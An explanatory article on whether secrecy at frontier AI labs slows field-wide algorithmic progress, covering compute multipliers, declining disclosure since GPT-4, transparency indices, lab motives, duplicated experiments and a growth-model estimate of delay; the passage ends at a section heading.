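# Does secrecy at AI labs slow algorithmic progress across the field?

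## What is algorithmic progress, and what does "field-wide" mean?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved rapidly partly because of such progress and partly because developers train them with more and more computing power. Company researchers used to publish many of their methods. After 2020, frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, disclosed less and less about how they build their best systems. Whether this secrecy slows the field as a whole depends partly on what counts as the field's progress.

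### Compute, and how a better method can stand in for it

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

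Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large, varied body of text. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves and reasons. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a pretrained model, V3, and about a month later released R1, which added a reasoning stage to V3.

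Better methods can appear at either stage, and their value is usually expressed as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed for a given performance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those companies, and outsiders cannot check his estimate.

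Suppose a lab's old recipe needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and the lab then finds a method with a 3x multiplier. It can now reach the same score with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Or it can keep using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and get the model that the old recipe would have produced with 2.7 × 10²⁵, a figure researchers call effective compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first result the access effect and the second the performance effect, and stresses that both happen at once. Developers with little compute can build models they couldn't build before, while the developer with the most compute moves further ahead.

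Independent multipliers compound, so five improvements of 1.2x together give about 2.5x. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in just two large models, Meta's LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Innovations like these can save a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while the biggest LLaMA 3.1 model took some 31 million hours on more powerful chips, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The ratio is not a compute multiplier, because the chips and the models both differ, but Epoch AI attributes much of the saving to better methods.

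Some methods help more the larger the training run, so giving each method a single number is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These runs were tiny by current standards, so applying the result to modern models requires a very large extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, a small developer that tries such a method may see hardly any benefit, and only developers who can afford a large test will learn how much the method helps.

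Epoch AI also argues that most of the measured gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, which is why it prefers the term "software progress". If so, a lab that keeps its data recipe secret is protecting most of its advantage.

### Three things that "field-wide" can mean

"The field has progressed" can mean that the best methods known to anyone, secret or public, have improved. It can also mean that shared knowledge has improved, meaning the methods and results that any competent developer can learn from public sources. Or it can mean that the average efficiency of all developers has risen, however they got their methods.

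An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three labs start the year with the same public recipe. Lab A owns 80 per cent of their combined compute, and labs B and C own 10 per cent each. During the year, A finds a method with a 3x multiplier, and B and C find nothing.

| Improvement over the year | A publishes | A keeps the method secret |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods known to anyone | 3x | 3x |
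| Shared knowledge | 3x | none |
| Average efficiency, counting each lab equally | 3x | about 1.7x |
| Average efficiency, weighting labs by compute | 3x | 2.6x |

Secrecy has not slowed progress as measured by the best methods known, but there has been no progress at all in shared knowledge. The average falls somewhere between and depends a good deal on how the labs are weighted. If one lab owns most of the chips and keeps its method secret, the three labs' combined effective compute is only slightly lower than if it had shared the method, even though the other two labs are no better off than before.

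Now suppose B finds a different method, worth 2x, and its gain multiplies with A's. If both labs publish, all three have a 6x recipe. If neither does, A has 3x, B has 2x and C has nothing new, so no lab has the 6x recipe even though both methods are known within the field. Secrecy therefore leaves the best recipe any lab can use unchanged only in special cases, such as when one lab makes all the discoveries that matter or the others only rediscover what it already has.

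The example also treats secrets as permanent, which they are not. Diffusion is the spread of a method from the developer that found it to others, whether through publication, staff moves, leaks or independent rediscovery. Lag is the time between one developer reaching a method or capability and others matching it. The lag depends on what counts as a match. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that DeepMind's comparable model, Gopher, came seven months after GPT-3. It took 23 months for Meta to openly release a model as good as GPT-3. A short lag in capability does not prove that a method has spread, because a rival can sometimes reach the same result with a different method or more compute.

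A steady lag in publication leaves the rest of the field behind the best labs, but it doesn't permanently slow the field's rate of progress. If the best methods improve 3x every year and each one becomes public exactly a year after its discovery, shared knowledge stalls for the first year of the delay. After that, it stays a factor of three behind the best labs but grows as fast as they do. For the rate to stay lower, the lag would have to keep growing, or the labs would have to discover less because they can't see one another's work.

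Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ in which of these quantities they measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as the fall in pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most of its data come from around 200 papers, so its estimate depends on what developers were willing to describe. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) splits the differences in test scores among 809 language models into the effect of compute, a shared improvement over time, an advantage specific to each developer and a remainder specific to each model.

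The regression's "shared" component is the average efficiency gain across developers in a given period, so it is closer to a measure of average efficiency than of shared knowledge. If five labs separately discovered the same technique and all kept it secret, the regression would count much of the gain as shared. The developer-specific component isn't a pure measure of secrets either, because it also includes the effects of engineering skill, good datasets and access to a stronger model to learn from.

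MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. This rate mostly reflects the progress of labs behind the leader. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can greatly speed up that progress without adding to what the leading lab can do.

### What a lab can withhold

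In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. For example, a lab can publish its weights without releasing its data, or describe an architecture in detail without mentioning the variants that failed.

| What the lab withholds | What a rival would get from it |
|---|---|
| Papers | The method and the evidence that it works, though the rival must still implement it |
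| Architecture details | The model's size and internal design, which a rival can copy directly |
| Data recipes | Sources, filters, proportions, synthetic text and practice tasks for post-training |
| Code | A working implementation, including the engineering that papers tend to leave out |
| Weights | The finished model, to run, adapt or distil |
| Negative results | Ideas to skip, and the compute that testing them would have cost |
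| Internal measurements | Evidence on which methods keep their value in a large run, and what scores the lab has reached |

Papers, architecture details, data recipes and code help a rival build its own model. Weights help too, but they don't show how the model was trained. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but Amodei notes that outsiders cannot verify how many tokens DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, so they cannot fully confirm what it cost.

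Negative results can be valuable even though they contain no new method, because many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, as an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI has said of his own work on pretraining. A rival that doesn't know about those failures has to run the same expensive tests. Internal measurements of how a method behaves at scale are also valuable, because they help a rival choose what to build even when it already knows every candidate from the public literature.

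By contrast, a bare test score, a demonstration or a product on sale shows rivals only that something is possible, which is still useful to know. Once one lab has done something, others put serious effort into doing it too, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. A company that sells access to its models cannot easily hide what they can do, even if it publishes no papers. It can hide this only by keeping a model in-house, in which case rivals may not know that there is something to look for.

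### A comparison with a world that does not exist

The effect of secrecy is the difference between how fast methods improve now and how fast they would improve if the same labs, with the same money and chips, published what they now withhold. Both rates depend on the chosen meaning of "field-wide".

Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed in the 2020s if labs had stayed open. Comparing the years before and after they became secretive is a poor substitute, because so much else changed. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold between the first period, which began in late 2022, and the last, which ended in early 2025. That increase alone could have sped up progress, even if secrecy kept it slower than it would have been in an open field. Epoch AI says of its own line of work that records of existing models cannot show what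 would have happened if, say, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Questions like these take experiments, and no one can run one in which every frontier developer publishes.

Secrecy also hides the evidence needed to judge its effects. Measuring how fast methods improve requires the compute, performance and date of many models. Pilz and colleagues already noted in 2023 that frontier developers' reluctance to share such basics made their internal efficiency hard to estimate. If a method never became public, outsiders don't know when a lab found it, how much it helped or how many other labs also found it.

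The phrase "the same money and the same chips" is a simplifying assumption, because investors may fund a lab in the hope that its discoveries stay its own. Bostrom separates two cases. If a single lab chooses to be more open than its commercial interest dictates, most of the worry about weaker incentives goes away, and he thinks it plausible that the choice speeds progress, at least for basic research and better processes. If a law or a norm pushes every developer towards openness, spending on research might fall, and he finds the overall effect ambiguous. Secrecy may therefore slow the field when money and chips are fixed, but not when secrecy can affect how much of them labs get, and evidence on one question does not settle the other.

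## How much less do frontier developers publish than before?

Frontier developers still publish many papers, but since 2023 they have disclosed much less about how they build their best models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer even report how many parameters their largest models have. No lab ever released everything, so the size of the change depends on what developers used to disclose.

### What developers disclosed about GPT-3 and its rivals

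OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, architecture, sources of training text, training compute and main training settings. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the finished dataset. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API, a service that takes in text and returns the model's reply.

Other developers published and withheld much the same things. Rethink Priorities' case studies covered nine models of this kind, all from 2022 or earlier. Nearly every developer published its model's architecture and hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. Developers kept the training code private for five of the nine models, and only EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released its full dataset. Rethink Priorities knew of no developer that had given outsiders the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 before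 Meta did so in May 2022.

EleutherAI based the hyperparameters for its 20-billion-parameter model on GPT-3's published ones because it could not afford to search for good ones itself. Rethink Priorities estimates that published hyperparameters save about 8 per cent of the compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 20 per cent. This estimate is a rough guide at best, since it combines one practitioner's opinion with the researcher's own judgement, and it covers only one of the things OpenAI disclosed. Rethink Priorities judged that the published details about architecture and training, taken together, did more to spread GPT-3's methods than the code, datasets and weights that some developers later released.

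In late 2022, Rethink Priorities put a 70 per cent probability on the three leading language model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, being more closed on average in every later year than they were at the time. Publishing helped labs recruit, because researchers want credit for their work and want their peers to be able to check it. But labs also wanted to keep a technical lead, protect commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention and prevent misuse. Rethink Priorities thought these reasons would outweigh the benefit to recruitment as models became more capable, and the first clear confirmation that developers were becoming more closed came within months.

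### The turn in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report. The report covered test scores and safety work in detail but left out almost everything a rival could have used to build a similar model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers make an unusually clean comparison because the same company wrote both.

| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
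|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Published | Withheld |
| Architecture | Described | Withheld, except that it is a transformer |
| Hyperparameters | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Sources and proportions published | Withheld, except that some was public and some licensed |
| Training compute | Published | Withheld |
| Training code and weights | Withheld | Withheld |
| Test scores | Published | Published |

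OpenAI was no more secretive about code and weights than before, but it stopped publishing details of architecture and training, which Rethink Priorities had found to matter most for diffusion.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended the change in an interview with The Verge. He said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He argued that if AI is going to become extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source".

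In the same year, Google began letting researchers release a paper only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its own products. Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, but Fox Business, relaying a Washington Post story, reports that it had come to worry that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The Post's sources were people familiar with the meeting where Google announced the policy.

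Secrecy had become routine at the leading AI companies by early 2024. Some were asking employees to keep their results secret or to stop publishing papers altogether, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google announced in 2022 that its model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but it shared little about how PaLM's successor, Gemini, worked.

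In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI research division, had further tightened its publication rules. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that its internal review had become harder to pass.

These restrictions differ in how long they keep a method secret. A six-month embargo only postpones publication. Google's product rule sets no fixed delay, since a finding can wait a long time for a product. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 set no date for publishing what it left out. Stricter review can also stop a paper from ever appearing, and outsiders cannot count the papers it stops.

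### What the transparency indices measure

The best-known measure of disclosure by AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce annually. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

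The index cannot show how far disclosure fell from its 2020 level, because the industry had already become more secretive by the time the first edition came out in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report.

The later rise and fall are hard to interpret too, because the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers scored ten companies on public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of that year's improvement came from the new procedure. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored 14. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

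Changes at individual companies are more informative than the average. Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's drop may partly reflect its lack of a company report, though not reporting is also a way of disclosing less. That doesn't explain the drops at OpenAI and Meta, which both had company reports. The new indicators may have lowered their scores somewhat, but Google and Amazon were scored on the same indicators and lost far fewer points. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

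Wan and colleagues also found cases in which a company withheld information it had previously disclosed. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model. In 2025 it did not disclose its training compute, though it was still one of the three highest-scoring companies.

Most of the index has little to do with algorithmic progress. Only three of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition fall under training methods, and they cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage and access to the code. Another 20 concern data and nine concern compute, though these include the pay of data workers and the water that a training run uses. More than a third cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and protection for whistleblowers. A company can therefore score well without revealing anything useful to a rival, or score poorly despite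 describing its methods in detail. DeepSeek belongs to a middle group that averaged 36, yet it disclosed enough in its report on V3 for Barnett to catalogue many of the model's pretraining innovations.

The breakdown by topic is more useful than the total for judging whether secrecy slows progress. Companies were least open about training data, training compute and what happens once people use their models. If Epoch AI is right that most measured efficiency gains may come from better data, secrecy about training data could hide a large part of recent progress.

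The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has figures that go back further. It uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. In 2020, about as many models on the list had open-source training code as had unreleased training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 models and made it open source for four.

This overstates how much the leading labs changed, since OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training code either. The list also includes fewer academic models than before. In 2025, companies on their own produced 87 of the notable models and universities on their own produced one. If companies release code less often than universities do, the share of models with open code would fall as companies' share of the list grew, even if no company changed its policy.

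Stanford HAI finds that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, and that several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also lack published figures for dataset size and training time. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the biggest models may be larger, because the labs most likely to have built them no longer report their size. Training compute has kept rising, but for many models the figure is an outside estimate based on hardware, usage patterns or test scores.

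### Many papers, fewer methods

Total paper counts can't show whether frontier developers publish less than before, because they cover every kind of AI and every kind of company. A frontier lab could stop publishing altogether without visibly changing them. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI. Companies produced 11.5 per cent of the 2024 papers whose authors' affiliations are known.

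The frontier labs still publish research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it tracks. For generative AI overall, Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four academic institutions combined. But citations build up over years, so a lab's total can stay high long after it has stopped describing its best methods. Safety research can also be influential without helping anyone train a better model more cheaply.

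Daniel Zhang of Stanford, who helped set up the transparency index, told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies were still publishing a lot of AI research but that their papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Anthropic, for example, said at the time that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities. A lab with such a policy could publish more papers every year while adding very little to shared knowledge about efficient training.

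A bioRxiv preprint from July 2026 seems at first to show a much more severe lack of publication. The team, which included the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis, identified 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They found 2,077 papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, and more than half of the companies had none. Celina Zhao described the results in *Science*, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* quotes her article at length.

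Among the companies that did publish, the top 5 per cent received over 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Yet only eight researchers at OpenAI, which employs roughly 4,500 people, had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

These figures show that publishing is rare among valuable AI startups, but they don't show that it has declined, because a company that has never published has not become more secretive. Most of the 317 companies are not frontier developers, and the count leaves out Google and Meta because it covers only private startups. It also omits technical reports and blog posts, where AI companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told *Science* that the choice between journals and blogs matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or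 weights for others to check and build on its work. By that standard, a detailed technical report on a company website is more useful to the field than a journal article on a side project.

Nobody appears to have published a count, by lab and year, of papers that disclose methods used in a frontier model. Making one would be difficult because someone would have to judge whether each paper contained enough detail to be useful, and also find out whether the lab had used the method in its best model. Outsiders usually can't know whether the lab used it. Publication doesn't show that it did, since a lab may publish a technique because it has found a better one or because the technique didn't work well enough to keep.

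The evidence for a decline in useful disclosure therefore comes mainly from direct comparisons, such as GPT-3 with GPT-4 and PaLM with Gemini, and from reports of stricter internal rules. This is good evidence that the leading closed labs now describe their best models in much less detail, but outsiders can't use it to estimate what share of discoveries these labs withhold, because they don't know how many the labs make.

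Frontier labs have occasionally disclosed more than before. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released figures on how well its pretrained models have predicted text over time and urged other labs to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

### Why developers say they withhold

Competition is the most commonly cited motive. OpenAI gave it as a reason for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report, and Anthropic told Albergotti that it held back capabilities research for competitive reasons. Google reportedly had the same motive for its product rule.

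AI companies have few ways to profit from a discovery once they have published it. A drug company can publish a new compound and rely on a patent to keep rivals from selling it. Google patented parts of the transformer and published the design in 2017, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told *Science* that he doubted anyone was paying Google for it.

The second motive is safety. The GPT-4 report cites it, and it was the core of Sutskever's argument that nobody should open-source a technology this powerful. Some people at Google had similar concerns before ChatGPT. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Rethink Priorities that ethical worries were the main reason the company had not released its chatbot model LaMDA, and that she thought her managers were sincere. But Google published a paper about LaMDA in 2022, which shows that a company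 can keep a model private for safety reasons and still publish research on it.

Safety and competition are hard to separate as motives when a lab withholds everything, but some policies fit one better than the other. Competition explains Google's rule of launching a product before publishing much better than safety does, because launching first protects Google's commercial lead but doesn't make a paper less useful to someone building a harmful system. Anthropic's practice of publishing safety work and holding back capabilities research fits either motive, although the company gave competition as its reason.

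Legal risk may be a third reason for secrecy, especially about data. Fox Business points out that developers could face liability for training on copyrighted material, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company facing this risk has reason to hide its data sources even from people who will never build a competing model, so less competition would not remove that reason.

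A lab's main motive for secrecy affects what it withholds. A lab worried about misuse would mainly withhold dangerous capabilities and the weights of models that have them. A lab worried about rivals would withhold whatever saves it the most compute, including harmless improvements such as a better way to filter web pages. Secrecy aimed at rivals is more likely to slow algorithmic progress elsewhere, and most of what the labs have said about their policies suggests that competition is their main motive.

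### What outside evaluators may publish

Protecting trade secrets has also become an issue in safety testing. Frontier labs let some outside organisations test their models for dangerous behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a closer arrangement called embedded evaluation, in which the evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence".

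Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two companies were asking for much more control in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

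Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it has made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation.

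Evaluators' reports were never a major source of training methods, so tighter control over them would probably do little direct harm to algorithmic progress. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks, and a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The labs and evaluators have also discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Those measures would restrict the knowledge evaluators can carry from one lab to another, as well as what they can publish.

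## How could secrecy slow progress?

A training method can be very expensive to discover, but once it is known, any number of labs can use it at once. Economists call such a good non-rival, and Bostrom bases his 2017 argument about openness on this property. He argues that in the short term, releasing existing research lets more developers use the best current techniques. He expected the effect to be small because so much AI research was already public. Leading labs now withhold far more, so by his reasoning, releasing their research would have a larger effect today.

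Bostrom argues that over the medium term, a period long enough for new research to reach practical use, openness reduces duplicated effort by letting researchers at different organisations see one another's results. But it also weakens incentives, so he is unsure whether requiring openness would speed progress. He expected small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. However, he was writing about a field that was already mostly open, and he gives no figure for what the field loses when its leading labs become secretive.

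### Repeated experiments

Most of AI labs' research compute goes into experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into training that did not directly produce a released model. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. If rival labs run many of the same experiments, the field could be using much of its compute on questions that someone has already answered.

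Labs that keep their results secret can end up repeating many of each other's tests. In an invented example, five labs have the same list of ten equally promising ideas, and each has the resources to test four, which it picks at random. The chance that a given lab skips a given idea is 0.6, so the chance that all five skip it is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Together the labs test about 9.2 of the ten ideas on average. They run 20 tests to do so, so about 54 per cent of the tests are repeats. If they had divided the list among themselves, ten tests would have covered every idea.

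The share of repeats depends heavily on the length of the list. With 100 promising ideas, the same 20 tests would cover about 18.5 of them, and only 8 per cent would be repeats. Labs will also repeat more tests than they would by picking at random if they agree on which ideas look best, and fewer if they have different specialities.

Secrecy leads labs to duplicate work, and it also keeps each lab from learning the others' results. In the ten-idea example, each lab knows four results, while the field as a whole has 9.2. With 100 ideas, labs duplicate hardly any work, but each knows only four of the field's 18.5 results. So a low rate of duplication doesn't show that secrecy does little harm.

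Publication also can't prevent all duplicate work, because it helps only if a result comes out before a rival starts the same test. Labs that race to try the same new idea will repeat one another's work even if they all publish promptly.

### Unreported failures

If only two of the ten ideas work, about four fifths of the repeated tests are of ideas that fail, so labs that published only their successes would still run most of the repeated tests. Research papers mostly report what worked, so the more open field of the 2010s must have wasted much effort this way too. Returning to the publishing habits of that time would recover only part of what the labs lose by keeping everything secret.

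Even a published failure may not show that the idea is bad. A method can also fail because the code has a bug or the researchers chose poor settings, and a rival that suspects either will reasonably run the test again. Reports of failures save the most compute when they include enough detail to rule out bugs and poor settings.

### Ideas that sit in different labs

In the same example, good ideas can end up in separate labs. If two of the ten ideas work, there is an 85 per cent chance that the five labs discover both between them. The chance that at least one lab discovers both is only 51 per cent, and for any particular lab it is 13 per cent. So about one time in three, the labs discover both ideas between them, but no single lab has both and can combine them.

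Secrecy matters a lot when the gains from different methods multiply. It matters even more when one method works only in combination with another. A lab that tests the first method alone will see no benefit and drop it, with no way of knowing that a rival already has the second.

Secrecy hurts small labs the most. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which every developer must make all the relevant discoveries itself. A group's chance of winning the race to advanced AI would then rise more than proportionally with its size, unless the successful design turned out to be very simple. If development were open and a group only had to add one last insight to a shared stock of ideas to win, its chance would be roughly proportional to its size.

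### Outsiders with old baselines

Researchers at universities and small companies test new methods against the best training recipe they know. If the leading labs are two years ahead of that recipe, an outside team may spend months fixing a weakness that those labs have already removed. Its paper can be sound and add to shared knowledge without improving the best methods. The team may also abandon an idea that would help a frontier recipe because it does nothing for the older one.

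According to Cunningham and colleagues, the basic public model of how pretraining performance depends on data and compute is still Chinchilla, from 2022. They write that the corresponding scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which show how performance improves as labs use more compute, "remain largely unpublished". A researcher outside the labs who has a new reinforcement learning method therefore has little to help predict whether it would still be useful in a large run.

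How much secrecy slows progress on the best methods depends on how much outsiders would otherwise contribute. They may be well placed to think of new ideas but lack the compute to test them at scale. Secrecy affects outsiders' own models more directly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assuming for simplicity that everyone benefits from better algorithms and data. Secret innovations could slow small developers substantially, according to the paper, but in its framework they still catch up in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop.

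### Weaker checking

In the five-lab example, two or more labs test about 6.6 of the ten ideas. These repeats would have some value in an open field, because researchers could compare the results and find mistakes, but secretive labs run the same tests without comparing results.

Suppose a test passes every good idea but also passes a bad one 20 per cent of the time. A lab that tested ten ideas, two of them good, would accept both good ones and, on average, 1.6 bad ones. A second independent test of everything that passed would cut the average number of bad ones to about 0.3. A secretive lab can run the second test itself, but it has to pay for the work, and its own researchers are more likely than outsiders to repeat a mistake made in the first test.

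Weaker checking is probably a smaller problem than the others for methods that labs use themselves. A lab that puts a useless method into a very large training run wastes its own money, so it has reason to check first. Weaker checking should matter more for claims that labs announce without enough detail to reproduce, since other researchers may spend time pursuing them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI.

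### An equation for the growth of methods

These losses could slow the field permanently, or they could set it back by a fixed amount and then stop growing. Economists have a standard equation that helps to separate the two. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because many earlier models implied that more research would mean faster growth, which did not match the history of industrialised economies. Applied to AI, it is:

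dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

| Symbol | Meaning | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The stock of methods, measured as efficiency | If A doubles, the same performance takes half the compute |
| dA/dt | The speed at which A rises | The amount of new progress per year |
| L | Research inputs | Researchers and experimental compute |
| θ (theta) | The overall productivity of research | A constant that covers everything else |
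| λ (lambda) | Crowding | At 1, doubling the inputs doubles the speed of discovery; at 0.5, it raises it by only 41 per cent |
| φ (phi) | The effect of past ideas on new ones | Above 0, past ideas help; below 0, they make new ideas harder to find |

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Efficiency can then grow at a steady rate only if research inputs keep growing.

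### What happens to a lab on its own

The following derivation compares two versions of the field with the same total research inputs, which grow at a steady rate n. In the open version, everyone works from one shared stock of methods. In the closed version, a lab with a share s of the inputs learns nothing from anyone else. The comparison is an illustration, not an estimate of how far behind any real lab is.

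For efficiency to grow at a constant rate g, the growth in L^λ must offset the decline in A^(φ−1). This requires λn = (1−φ)g, so g = λn/(1−φ). The lab's share does not appear in this formula, so in the long run the isolated lab improves at the same rate as the pooled field.

The isolated lab's level of efficiency is lower, however. Rearranging the growth-rate formula gives A = (θ/g)^(1/(1−φ)) · L^(λ/(1−φ)). *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) derives the same long-run path for the economy, apart from the constant θ. On this path, the current level of inputs fully determines A, so the isolated lab, with inputs of sL, has the efficiency that the pooled field had when its total inputs were sL.

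Inputs grow by a factor of e^(nT) over T years. The pooled field was at the isolated lab's present level T years ago, where e^(nT) = 1/s, so the delay is:

T = ln(1/s)/n

If inputs triple every year, n is ln 3, or about 1.1, and a lab with a third of the inputs is exactly one year behind (ln 3/ln 3). If inputs double every year, it is about 1.6 years behind (ln 3/ln 2). The delay does not depend on λ or φ.

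| Lab's share of inputs | Delay if inputs triple yearly | Delay if inputs double yearly | Delay if inputs grow 20% yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 1.2 years |
| One third | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |

Research inputs have recently come close to tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also note that limited power and capital could slow the growth of compute. If research inputs grew more slowly, the current level of secrecy would cause a much longer delay.

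In this model, total secrecy therefore delays progress but doesn't permanently lower its rate. The delay grows gradually, because labs keep what they learned before the field closed, and then levels off. Suppose an open field closes overnight and splits into three equal labs, with inputs tripling yearly and λ at 1. Each lab is about half a year behind the pooled field after one year, 0.8 years behind after two and 0.93 years behind after three. The growth rate drops to a third of its old value on the first day and then gradually recovers. If λ is 0.4, the rate drops only to about 64 per cent of its old value, but the delay builds more slowly and reaches about 0.7 years after three years. In either case, someone measuring progress during the first year or two could easily mistake the temporary slowdown for a permanent one.

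The formula also helps to compare duplication with the other ways secrecy slows progress. If five equal labs shared all their results but still spent 54 per cent of their research repeating each other's work, they would progress as if they had only 46 per cent of the inputs. With inputs tripling yearly, the delay would be about eight months. If they shared nothing, each would have only a fifth of the inputs to learn from, and the delay would be about a year and a half.

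### When the rate falls for good

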